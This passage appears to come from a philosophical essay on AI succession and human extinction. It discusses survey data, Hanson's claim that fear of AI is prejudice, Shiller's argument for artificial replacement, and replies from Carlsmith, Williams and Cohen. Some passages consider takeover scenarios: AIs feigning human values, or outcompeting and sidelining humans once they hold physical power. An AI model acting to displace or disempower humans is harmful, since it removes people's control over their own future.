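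| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic question** | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| **Zebras** | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| **Sterility** | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| **Long-term reminder** | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| **Very good future** | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him that human extinction would be uniquely bad, and he was right. In the basic version of Schubert and colleagues' study, fewer than a quarter of British and American respondents agreed with him. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people think about the victims, and the death of 80% of humanity already involves an unimaginable number of them. The responses about zebras support this. People seem to find it easier to mourn zebras as a species because they are less upset about each dead zebra than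 about each dead person.

The sterility version is the closest to dwindling, since nobody dies. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The smaller rise in America narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the effect may be weaker than the British result suggests. Sterility is also an imperfect test of peaceful extinction, because most people who lost the ability to have children wouldn't have chosen to lose it. People who didn't find universal sterility uniquely bad don't necessarily disagree with Scheffler. They could be as horrified as he is by an infertile world and still think that sterilizing the first four-fifths of humanity made a bigger difference than sterilizing the remaining fifth.

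Describing a very good future had by far the largest effect. This fits the first study, in which people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51). People who did better on a short test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might come to this view if they thought harder about it, but call the evidence only suggestive.

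The size of the jump is hard to interpret because the version with the very good future also changed two other things. Participants read that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, where the reminder had only left this possible, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Either change could have shifted people's answers even if they didn't care much about how happy the future would be.

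The table also leaves out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. They made up 8% to 22% of the public, depending on the version, and 34% of the Oxford students who saw the basic question. People who would rather humanity died out completely than survived in ruins were therefore excluded before the main question, and they may be among those who would be calmest about a successor.

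The experiment's crucial limitation for understanding succession is that the very good future belonged to humans, so the results don't show whether people mainly minded losing the humans or losing a world without war or depression. People who mainly minded losing that world might feel much better about extinction if happy machines were going to live in it instead, and could keep the knowledge and culture too, but the machines' happiness would be irrelevant to people who mainly minded losing the humans.

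### The question that surveys leave out

No published survey seems to include a direct question about whether people would accept being succeeded by happy, wise or otherwise better AIs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions about replacement, but they are about whether people will still want human doctors and teachers in 10–20 years. Polls about AI and extinction, like the one behind Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, usually measure people's predictions. These don't show how people feel about extinction, since someone who expects it could feel anything about it, including relief.

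The closest evidence may be a Sentience Institute survey that asked about the universe and offered "one without humans" as a possible answer. But we can't tell from that answer alone whether the people who chose it were imagining a universe of happy machines or a lifeless one.

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting Parfit's comparison. Participants would rank three futures. In the first, humans live very well for a very long time. In the second, humans peacefully die out, and equally happy artificial minds live just as well for just as long. In the third, humans peacefully die out and nobody follows them. Participants would then say whether it's worse to lose the humans, as in the move from the first future to the second, or to lose the happy machines as well, as in the move from the second to the third. If most people thought losing the humans was worse, they would care mainly about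 the future being human. The opposite answer would mean they cared more about it being good. Some people might even prefer the third future to the second, which would mean they were repelled partly by the machines themselves.

Researchers would need to check that participants believed the story. Only 35% of the census-matched Americans in AIMS thought sentient AI was possible, so many people might read "happy AIs" as a figure of speech. Researchers should also ask participants whether they would consent to each outcome, separately from how they rank it, because someone might prefer that AIs outlive humanity than that nothing does, without wanting AIs to replace us.

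A second study could test which qualities of a successor matter most to people. It could use a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions that vary in several ways at once and researchers work out how much each feature contributes to the judgements. Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis published one in 2024 on which features of AIs lead people to give them moral concern. The new study could vary whether the successors are conscious, whether humans agreed to the change, and how long it takes.

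### How often the successor idea comes up

Pollsters may have missed the question because people who discuss AI in public seldom ask it. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Its lists add up to 216 lines of argument about existential risk, including 36 under the heading of whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. Some of those 36 have little to do with succession, including six in which the speaker simply expects AI to help with dangers like nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

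The idea appears most clearly in seven arguments by six speakers, who warned that AI could make humans obsolete and become dominant on Earth. Hopeful versions were about as common. Four speakers thought machines could carry life and a human legacy beyond the Earth even if biological humans died, and another three thought no possible future, whether of people, machines or hybrids, was inherently threatening. The idea is probably even rarer in ordinary conversation, since one host chose all the guests and many of them work on technology.

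The guests also disagreed much less about values than about what AI will do. Values accounted for about 11% of the root disagreements over existential risk, while forecasts and claims about cause and effect made up two-thirds. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But this is easy to agree on when the only alternative is survival, so asking them about a successor they admired would test their values better.

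A few guests did discuss value. One argued that human extinction would be less bad if AI caused it than if a biological disaster did, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and interesting things could go on happening in the universe. Another attributed the whole discussion of existential risk to status anxiety among prominent men in science, who are used to being the smartest person around and don't like the idea of losing that position to a machine.

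## The argument that fearing AI successors is prejudice against our descendants

Like the podcast guest who blamed status anxiety, Robin Hanson explains the fear of AI by the psychology of the people who feel it, but he traces the fear to evolution and concludes that it is a mistake. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. He thinks human-level AIs will be our descendants, and that people who dread them are "othering" their own family.

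Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) describes othering as marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. People do this when they expect a conflict and think a united front will serve them better than trading and negotiating with the other side. The article suggests that some people other AIs because the idea of a metal mind repels them, and some because they fear change and their fears grow to fill the gaps in what they know about future AIs.

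### From evolved fear to prejudice

Hanson's fullest statement of the argument is Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, from August 2023. He defends its claim about changing values on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution gave people a deep fear of strange and powerful others who live alongside them and might compete with them.
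2. Human-level AIs are not rivals of this kind. They don't exist yet, and when they do, they will be descendants who carry our cultural "genes".
3. Natural selection favours helping one's descendants, however strange they are.
4. Human values would drift a long way from ours even if nobody built AI, so future humans will be strange to us too.
5. Therefore, people who fear AIs much more than they fear future humans are showing in-group bias.

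Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants depends on an unusual definition of "genes". He uses the word for whatever parts of you shape your own behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years that meant mostly DNA, but he thinks most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Because we want AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those AIs help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these features on. So Hanson calls AIs "literally our descendants" and says fighting them because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

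Hanson compares this mistake to a fear of people leaving Earth. Someone might argue that Earth people dominate now, but space is much bigger, so if anyone leaves, space people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone here. To be safe, nobody should leave. Hanson thinks this is plainly wrong because there are no space people yet, and if there ever are, they will be our descendants as much as the people who stay behind. He sees building AI as another expansion, into the space of possible minds.

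The comparison with space settlers is only partly reassuring. Hanson concedes that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense to promote your own side. Anyone who expects that division has a reason to think about it before settlement begins. The first settlers on Mars would also take almost nothing from anyone on Earth, because space is mostly empty, whereas AIs will start out here and use the same land and electricity as everybody else.

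### Whether partiality explains the disagreement

In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including several who think AI is likely to kill everyone. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he concludes that the best single explanation for their disagreements is how strongly each person favours humans over AIs. Those who favour humans more strongly expect AIs to be more selfish, deceptive and able to organise a revolt, and they give less moral value to whatever AIs might experience. He argues that there would be no obvious reason for these opinions to go together if partiality weren't causing them.

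But someone who studied the evidence and decided that AIs would be dangerous would also expect them to be deceptive and good at organising, and might then come to feel partial towards humans. Hanson allows that fear can lead to partiality as well as result from it, so the fact that these opinions occur together doesn't show that the fear began as prejudice.

The limited survey evidence doesn't fit a single scale of partiality very well. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, the sample that saw more risk in AI also expressed more moral concern for it. If partiality alone explained people's attitudes, that sample should have expressed less concern.

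His 2023 claim that the fear grows with the strangeness of the others also has a problem. The androids in Ferrari and colleagues' photographs worried people more than less humanlike robots did, which fits a fear of impostors better than a fear of strangers.

Hanson says that he is on the autistic spectrum, and that this plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought. He adds that this doesn't make him wrong, but by the same reasoning, people whose psychology makes them less tolerant aren't wrong because of it either.

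### What Hamilton's rule says about helping an AI

Biologists have a standard way to work out when selection favours helping someone. According to a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene that makes its bearers help others will spread when

r × B > C

C is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 for an identical twin, 0.5 for a child and 0 for a stranger.

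Suppose that a woman who helps someone has one fewer child as a result, and the person she helps has three more. If she helps her own child, r × B is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. That is more than the one child she forgoes, so selection favours the help. If she helps an adopted child who is unrelated to her, r × B is 0 × 3, or 0, and selection works against the help. An AI has none of her DNA, so r × B is also 0 for an AI, even if it made a billion copies of itself.

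A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point with a quiz about a species in which some members adopt infants at random from the whole population and raise them. The adopters have more "descendants" in a loose sense, but the habit won't spread, because the infants who benefit are no more likely than others to carry the genes for adopting.

So if inheritance means DNA, the third premise is false for AIs. Selection favours helping even a great-great-grandchild whose way of life would shock her ancestor, because she carries about a sixteenth of that ancestor's DNA on average, whereas an AI carries none.

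### What changes if culture counts

Hanson would reply that the calculation leaves out most of what people pass on. When the rule is applied to culture, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random person to have picked up your habits and beliefs, and costs and benefits are counted in learners instead of babies. The cultural relatedness figures in this table are invented. The cost is always 1 and the benefit 3, so selection favours helping when r × B is greater than 1.

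| Recipient | DNA: r | DNA: r × B | Culture: r | Culture: r × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Child** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Adopted child** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **AI brought up in the family** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **AI trained on everyone's writing** | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The adopted child now counts as much as the biological one, which matches how most adoptive parents feel. An AI that grew up in the family counts too. But the AIs that companies actually build, trained by strangers on an enormous amount of text, barely count. Such an AI has learned only a little from this woman, about as much as from anyone else, so helping it does almost nothing to spread her culture in particular. Another reader of Hanson's blog objected on similar grounds that the AIs may be somebody's descendants but won't be most people's.

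Hanson could answer that the relevant contest is between human culture as a whole and something that inherited nothing from it, such as an alien civilisation. He expects our AIs to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we differ from those aliens, so compared with aliens, every AI we train is close kin. But our ancestors never competed with aliens, so selection can't have shaped anyone's instincts for that contest. That makes it hard to see why fearing AI would be an evolutionary mistake.

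The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (On Memetics, 2024) objects that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. Memes, units of culture that people copy from each other, pass down different lines from DNA and have their own generations. A celibate priest may leave thousands of cultural descendants and no biological ones. AIs will probably inherit our memes, but if they replace us, our DNA will die out. The blogger therefore sees hostility to AI as the expected response to competition between lineages.

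Selection doesn't favour all descendants alike either. The blogger points out that Hanson's definition would count the gut bacteria people excrete as descendants, though people haven't evolved to value them. Where the interests of DNA and culture conflict, he expects his DNA to get priority. That is too confident, since he blames falling birth rates on culture winning the competition for people's time and money. But he is right that selection on DNA and selection on culture can favour opposite things, and that calling the products of both "descendants" hides this conflict.

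### Whether we should value what selection favours

Even if Hanson were right about selection, it wouldn't follow that we ought to welcome AIs. A man who took natural selection as his guide to life would donate as much sperm as he could, and hardly anyone thinks men who don't are making a mistake. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked about the therapsids, the extinct animals from which mammals descend. The reader wanted to know why a therapsid clever enough to foresee mice should have cared whether there would be mice in 200 million years, or why it should have been upset if a mouse-like animal descended from a lizard appeared.

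Hanson made a subtler argument in the 2023 conversations, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. It starts from "fertile factions", groups whose success spreads your own genes or memes, such as your family or your region. An evolutionary theory predicts that we will favour them, and Hanson thinks this gives us some reason to stand by the feeling. Other loyalties, such as favouring your own generation over later ones or Earth over space, are infertile because they don't spread your genes or memes. He suspects that our minds learned to favour fertile factions and then over-generalised, so that we side with our own group whenever its rival seems very different, and AI feels about as different as anything could.

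This is a debunking explanation, which tries to weaken our reason to accept a belief by explaining why people hold it. It claims only that a particular feeling is misfiring, so it doesn't require anyone to worship natural selection. But it assumes that people who resist AI protect nothing of their own, which seems false given the sums above. If AIs take the places of humans, those people are protecting the only lineage that carries their DNA.

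The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to Hanson was more basic. In Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson said that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle what kinds of partiality he should have. Hanson answered that the evolutionary story could be a moral reason. It's a weak one, and he doesn't rely on it consistently. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what would make him wish nobody had built AI, Hanson said he would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with vast uniformity. He hoped they would make something interesting, with many complex parts. This judgement about what is worth having doesn't depend on selection.

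### Differences that warrant fear

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), reconstructs Hanson's charge without the biology. In this version, people who warn about AI fear it more than they fear future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property. They also expect AIs to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false. If he is right, the extra fear must come from arbitrary loyalty to an in-group.

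Put this way, the charge of prejudice depends on a forecast. If AIs are more likely to kill people than our grandchildren are, then fearing AIs more is good sense. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs will be safe before he can call the fear a bias, and he can't use the charge of bias as evidence of their safety.

He makes this forecast because he expects companies to design AIs to fit into roles built for humans, and law and competition to constrain them as they do people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI trained to do well in the human economy might behave as the job requires without having human values, much as an employee can be charming to customers he despises. And laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the physical power.

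It is also reasonable to fear some differences. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob who, unlike you, likes to murder people. If Bob is gaining power, you can reasonably protect your babies and try to stop him. Carlsmith admits that people have a long history of mistaking those who are merely different for those who want to kill their babies. Still, tolerance has limits, and every ethical view treats some differences as morally important. For example, explaining why it's fine to own a laptop but wrong to own a slave requires naming a difference between them.

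Hanson also suggests that those who fear AI look down on artificial minds. Carlsmith replies that this misdescribes AI's most prominent critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, is generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and doesn't mind that they are made of silicon. He fears a successor with nothing going on inside it that anyone could value. Carlsmith worries that humanity as a whole will treat digital minds horribly, and he thinks people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to this.

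One of Hanson's readers suspected that the two sides are picturing different things. Hanson imagines AIs with beliefs and values unlike ours, while his opponents imagine a process with no values at all, such as automated factories producing self-driving cars after the last human has died. That future would contain nobody to be prejudiced against. This difference seems to explain more of the disagreement than partiality does, because it accounts for people who would gladly hand the future to the right kind of artificial mind but dread the kind they expect companies to build.

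### Value drift and the case for steering

Hanson's strongest point is that people may be comparing AIs with an imaginary future in which humans stay much as they are. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the last hundred thousand years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he's right, our biological descendants will soon have values we would hate, perhaps while some of us are still alive.

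AI researchers call a system "aligned" when its goals are the ones people want it to have. By that standard, Hanson writes, the default future was never going to be aligned. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he listed some of the ways we have already let our own ancestors down: we no longer worship their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to family.

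Mowshowitz doubted that ancient people would judge us so harshly. He thought an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and come to approve of much of what he saw, including the abolition of slavery. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that anything our biological descendants come up with will come from human minds with human emotions, a limit digital minds don't have. Someone defending the post replied that the range of human values is terrifying enough already. That's true, as the history of the twentieth century shows, but even the worst human societies contained parents who loved their children, and nothing guarantees similar love among machines.

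The drift premise also undermines the claim that AIs are our descendants. Hanson counts them as family because they will inherit our culture, but he also expects culture to change beyond recognition. If he is right about both, AIs will lose what made them our descendants, and they will lose it sooner if they think and reproduce faster than people do. Biological descendants who forgot all our customs would still have our DNA. Hanson answers that some legacies get locked in, such as the locations of cities and the choice of computer languages, but AIs would inherit little from us if those were most of it.

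Carlsmith accepts Hanson's claims about how human values drift for the sake of argument, but draws the opposite conclusion. If our values were going to drift until the future was worthless by our current standards, anyone who cared about the future would have reason to steer it more. They could do this without freezing today's opinions, by leaving room for changes that people would endorse after thinking about them.

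Hanson objects that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control us. But Carlsmith points out that almost any being would be glad its makers didn't choose different values for it, even one that wanted to fill the universe with suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after thinking it over, would be glad that they didn't control us. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. He is left saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should accept a future that is equally horrifying to us.

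Hanson also calls this sort of control brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith replies with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paper clips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has a conscience, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that training a real AI is less innocent than this, since developers start with a system that already has tendencies and then change them. He is also still uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

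People fear more than drift. Aaronson said he would mind far less if each generation changed by one per cent than if something took over abruptly. Lantz suggests that most people who warn about AI are thinking of catastrophe, like rocks in front of a canoe, while Hanson is talking about distant shores. Drift over ten generations needn't hurt anyone now alive. Hanson's best reply is that fast enough drift would bring those distant changes within one lifetime, but then it would be sensible to fear both drift and catastrophe.

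### Whether AIs would act as one group

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it missed part of what Hanson means by othering. People tend to see members of an out-group as alike, and stories about an AI takeover often assume that the AIs will join forces. The commenter points out that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be no more united, in which case future conflicts over power could have humans and AIs on both sides.

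If so, thousands of copies of one model shouldn't count as a single agent. A violent plot would be hard to organise, since any AI the plotters approached might expose them. And an AI trained to catch other AIs lying would have no special reason to side with them against humans.

This is a good corrective to talking about "the AIs" as if they were a nation. But copies of a model differ from one another far less than clever people do, since they share the same training and so may share the same aims. Another commenter replied that the point assumes many AIs are reliably aligned, and that if they aren't, the result could look the same to us whether or not they united. Britain, France and Spain, for example, fought one another in the Americas for centuries, but their rivalry didn't stop them from taking the land of the people already living there. AIs could likewise sideline humans without a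 coalition if each outcompeted the humans around it.

Hanson expects self-interest to keep the peace. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, and he doubts that affection stops them. They hold back because of the law, and because anyone who joins the first grab has to worry about being next. He argues that AIs who shared our laws and markets would leave human property alone for the same reason. But this works only if nobody can tell where the grabbing will stop, and the line between humans and AIs is a very clear place to stop. Majorities have often robbed a clearly marked minority without much fear for themselves. Aaronson told Hanson that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the laws.

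### Hanson's later statements

Hanson has kept to this position. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases one of their core arguments as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. He objects that natural selection shaped humans too, so the same reasoning should make us doubt what our biological descendants will want once their circumstances change. That's a fair challenge, though the doubt is smaller for humans because we have seen how they behave in settings as different as ice-age camps and space stations.

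In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, about ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson now says that evolution made us suspicious of rivals who are quite similar to us, such as cousins, and indulgent towards descendants who are quite different. This fits the android photographs better than his older claim that fear grows with strangeness. But it also makes the fear of AI harder to explain as a reflex, because AIs very different from us shouldn't trigger it unless people already see them as rivals.

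The interviewer objected that there is a difference between "blood of your blood" and something you create. Hanson replied that "descendant" is a technical term in Darwinian theory, not a metaphor, and means any future thing that shares features with you because you caused it to. This requires more than being caused by us, so plastic doesn't qualify. But another of his readers had already asked whether super-intelligent llamas would be our descendants if we engineered them and looked after them. On this definition they would be, as long as they had picked up some of our ways. Biologists can define the word that way if it's useful, but the definition doesn't oblige anyone to love whatever fits it.

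Hanson adds that our AI descendants will see themselves as human even if we aren't sure they are. People embrace their ancestors more readily than their ancestors would have embraced them, he says, and the AIs will feel the same about us. They may, but a successor's belief that he is an heir is weak evidence on its own. Even a conqueror can claim to be the heir of the people he conquered, as Mehmed II did when he called himself Caesar of Rome after taking Constantinople in 1453.

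But he doesn't welcome every kind of replacement. He says in the interview that it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, and he wants AIs and humans to share laws and property rights so that it doesn't happen. His biggest worry about the future is a world government strong enough to forbid expansion and change.

Hanson also fears that AI successors will be delayed. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Daniel Faggella, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once kept civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. He told Info-Tech that the prospect of such a replacement means our future "looks bad", because the cultures that take over will be very different and will reject many things we hold dear. The members of those cultures will be human, descended from people alive today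 by DNA as well as by custom. If Hanson can regret what will be lost when they take over, other people can feel the same about machines without being bigots.

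## Whether preferring humans is a bias or a legitimate loyalty

Most of Hanson's opponents fear that AI successors would be dangerous, or that their lives would contain nothing of value. Suppose instead that the successors would be conscious, kind and happier than any human has ever been. Someone who still wanted humans to continue would need another reason, and the philosopher Derek Shiller doubts that there is a good one.

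### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that they can use the Earth's resources. His argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
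2. We will be able to leave out human faults. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when that changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial creatures.
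5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the change wouldn't cost people now alive very much.

He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and mostly defends the third. Almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't wreck the climate for a small gain. Yet a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the hotter world would have had a better life under the other policy. Our duty to the future must therefore be to choose a better-off population over a worse-off one, whoever belongs to it. And if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we must make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice.

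Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds, because he rules out force and suicide, allows that people may have a right to have natural children, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. Humans would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. This is close to the handover case. In a footnote, though, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

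He also answers some objections. If struggle gives life depth, he argues, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it, and humans are very unlikely to have that amount already. He expects perfecting humans instead to be harder than starting afresh, and humans would still need farmland. If having many kinds of creature makes the world better, artificial ones could vary more than we do, and a few small communities of humans could remain.

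The fifth premise looks the weakest to me. If Scheffler is right that people's projects depend on others living after them, the last generations could lose much even if they lived in perfect comfort. Shiller could reply that artificial offspring would carry on those projects, but this reply, like Danaher's similar proposal, only helps people who accept such offspring as a substitute.

### A human future and an artificial one in numbers

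The answer to Shiller also depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose there are two possible futures, with invented numbers. In the human future, 80 billion more people are born over the coming centuries. In the artificial future, people have no more children, and the same resources support 200 billion artificial minds. People alive today are slightly less happy in the artificial future because they miss having grandchildren.

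| | Lives | Welfare per life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human future: people alive today** | 8 billion | 60 | 480 billion |
| **Human future: later humans** | 80 billion | 60 | 4,800 billion |
| **Artificial future: people alive today** | 8 billion | 55 | 440 billion |
| **Artificial future: artificial minds** | 200 billion | 90 | 18,000 billion |

If we add up everyone's welfare, the human future totals 5,280 billion and the artificial one 18,440 billion, about three and a half times as much. The number of artificial minds explains only part of this difference, since with only 80 billion of them the artificial future would still total 7,640 billion.

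An ugly consequence of this method is that total welfare alone favours conquest by happy machines almost as strongly as it favours a peaceful handover. If the machines killed everyone on the first day, that would remove at most 440 billion from the artificial future, which would still be far ahead. Shiller avoids this conclusion by requiring that replacement involve only a small sacrifice on our part, but anyone who cares only about total welfare can't avoid it.

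If we now count only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, we exclude both later humans and artificial minds, because each group will exist only if we choose its future. The total is then 480 billion for the human future and 440 billion for the artificial one, so the human future is better by this count.

But the human future wins only because people alive today would miss having grandchildren. If they enjoyed the robots' company enough to score 61, the artificial future would win by 488 to 480, and humanity's disappearance wouldn't count against it. This method would also justify a policy that gave everyone alive one extra point and left a ruined planet to people who would score 5, as long as those people wouldn't otherwise have been born. Very few people can accept that, which is why Shiller starts from the duty not to ruin the future.

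Neither calculation gives any weight to whether the beings who live are human, so anyone who thinks this matters has to defend that view in some other way.

### Three claims that people run together

One person might reject Shiller's conclusion because they think humans matter more than other minds. Another might defend only what philosophers call partiality, the view that humans may favour each other, as a father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's without believing that her life is worth more. A third might object that nobody may end humanity without its consent, even if humans don't matter more.

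The claim that humans matter more is hard to defend. If an artificial mind suffers as much as a person with a broken leg, giving its pain less weight because it runs on silicon looks arbitrary. Our ability to reason and love doesn't justify the claim either, since Shiller's successors would do both better. The claim then rests on species alone, which makes it speciesism in the strict sense. The best replies to Shiller don't rely on that claim.

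### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* that we may favour humans. He thinks critics of speciesism misunderstand what people mean when they put humans first. People need only mean that humans are more important to *us*, which is unsurprising. They don't have to claim that humans are important to the universe, which has no point of view from which anything could be important.

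Williams's main opponent is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks we should decide how to treat a creature based on characteristics such as self-awareness, not its species. Williams asks why self-awareness should count as a reason if being human doesn't, since we value both. It doesn't help to answer that the universe is simply better for containing self-aware creatures, because that brings back the cosmic point of view.

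Singer could answer that suffering matters wherever it occurs, and that an impartial observer who felt all of it equally would correct our biases. Williams replies that feeling all the world's suffering for even a few seconds would be unendurable, and that anyone who acted on that experience would destroy the planet. He says we can and should extend our sympathy to other animals, but that we do so as humans.

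Williams then imagines that aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They find that too much loyalty to one's own species leads to instability, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle and others resist. Williams next supposes that these wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who have promised to give up every preference they can't justify to an impartial judge may have to agree. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

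Williams's story about the aliens is powerful, but it's a better objection to utilitarianism than to the rejection of speciesism. A person could believe that species is morally irrelevant and still fight the aliens, because it is wrong to kill innocent people of any species. She would resist just as hard if humans were about to remove the aliens. Williams has shown that one kind of impartial morality could lead someone to accept her own removal, but other kinds wouldn't.

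### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

A white supremacist could also ask "Which side are you on?" and say that white people are simply more important to him. If loyalty to one's species needs no further justification, it's unclear why loyalty to one's race should need any.

Williams argues that racism has a different structure from preferring humans. When challenged, few racists thought it enough to say "he's black". They invented further, false reasons, such as that black people were less intelligent. By contrast, "there are human beings in that burning building" is reason enough to send the fire engines. Williams adds that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. A white man who thinks the only moral question about black people is how to treat them is already prejudiced.

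This answer isn't good enough. A racist could drop the false science and say he just prefers his own kind, and his reason would have the same form as Williams's. An AI successor could also argue back. Williams recognises that this would change things, since he says that anyone who thought the only question about his aliens was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

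Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who complains that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If that theory is right, someone who doesn't care about artificial minds has no reason to make way for them, but a thoroughly committed racist also has no reason to stop being racist. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, thinks readers have misunderstood Williams's essay.

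A better reply starts by admitting that some loyalty to a people is legitimate. Williams compares those who resist his aliens to an ethnic group defending its culture against a larger one that wants to absorb it, and most of us don't think badly of Basques who want the Basques to survive as a people. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says it would be really strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. So caring about one's own group can't be all that makes racism wrong, and racists also deny other people what they are owed.

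Declining to build artificial successors is different from trying to stop demographic change, which a white supremacist may also defend as protecting his people from disappearing. Demographic change isn't killing anyone, and to stop it he would have to interfere with where real people live, whom they marry and how many children they have. People who decline to build successors don't interfere with anyone's life in this way, because the successors don't exist yet. Their decision doesn't discriminate against the successors, just as a couple's decision not to have a third child doesn't discriminate against that child.

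Defenders of humanity should accept that this reply has a limit, because conscious machines can be wronged once they exist. Deleting them, or keeping them in servitude so that the Earth stays human, would look a lot like what racists have done to other people. Loyalty to humans can justify not making successors far more easily than it can justify mistreating existing ones.

### Cohen on keeping what we have

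In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. One reason is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. Another is that we can have a special relation to it. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape or control everything.

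Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to carve a more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he would have failed to value *David* properly, as if the statue were just a container for beauty. Pugh and colleagues also describe a family who have an arthritic old dog, Jessie, and are offered a livelier puppy. Even if the puppy would make a better pet, there is something wrong with putting Jessie down to make room for it.

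Shiller treats humanity in just this way when he asks how much well-being the Earth's resources could produce and then chooses the best container for it. Cohen disagrees with him even about our faults. He considers whether genetic engineers should remove traits such as envy, and says he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes humans "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". Shiller could offer successors with well-chosen imperfections, but that wouldn't answer Cohen's objection, because they still wouldn't be ours.

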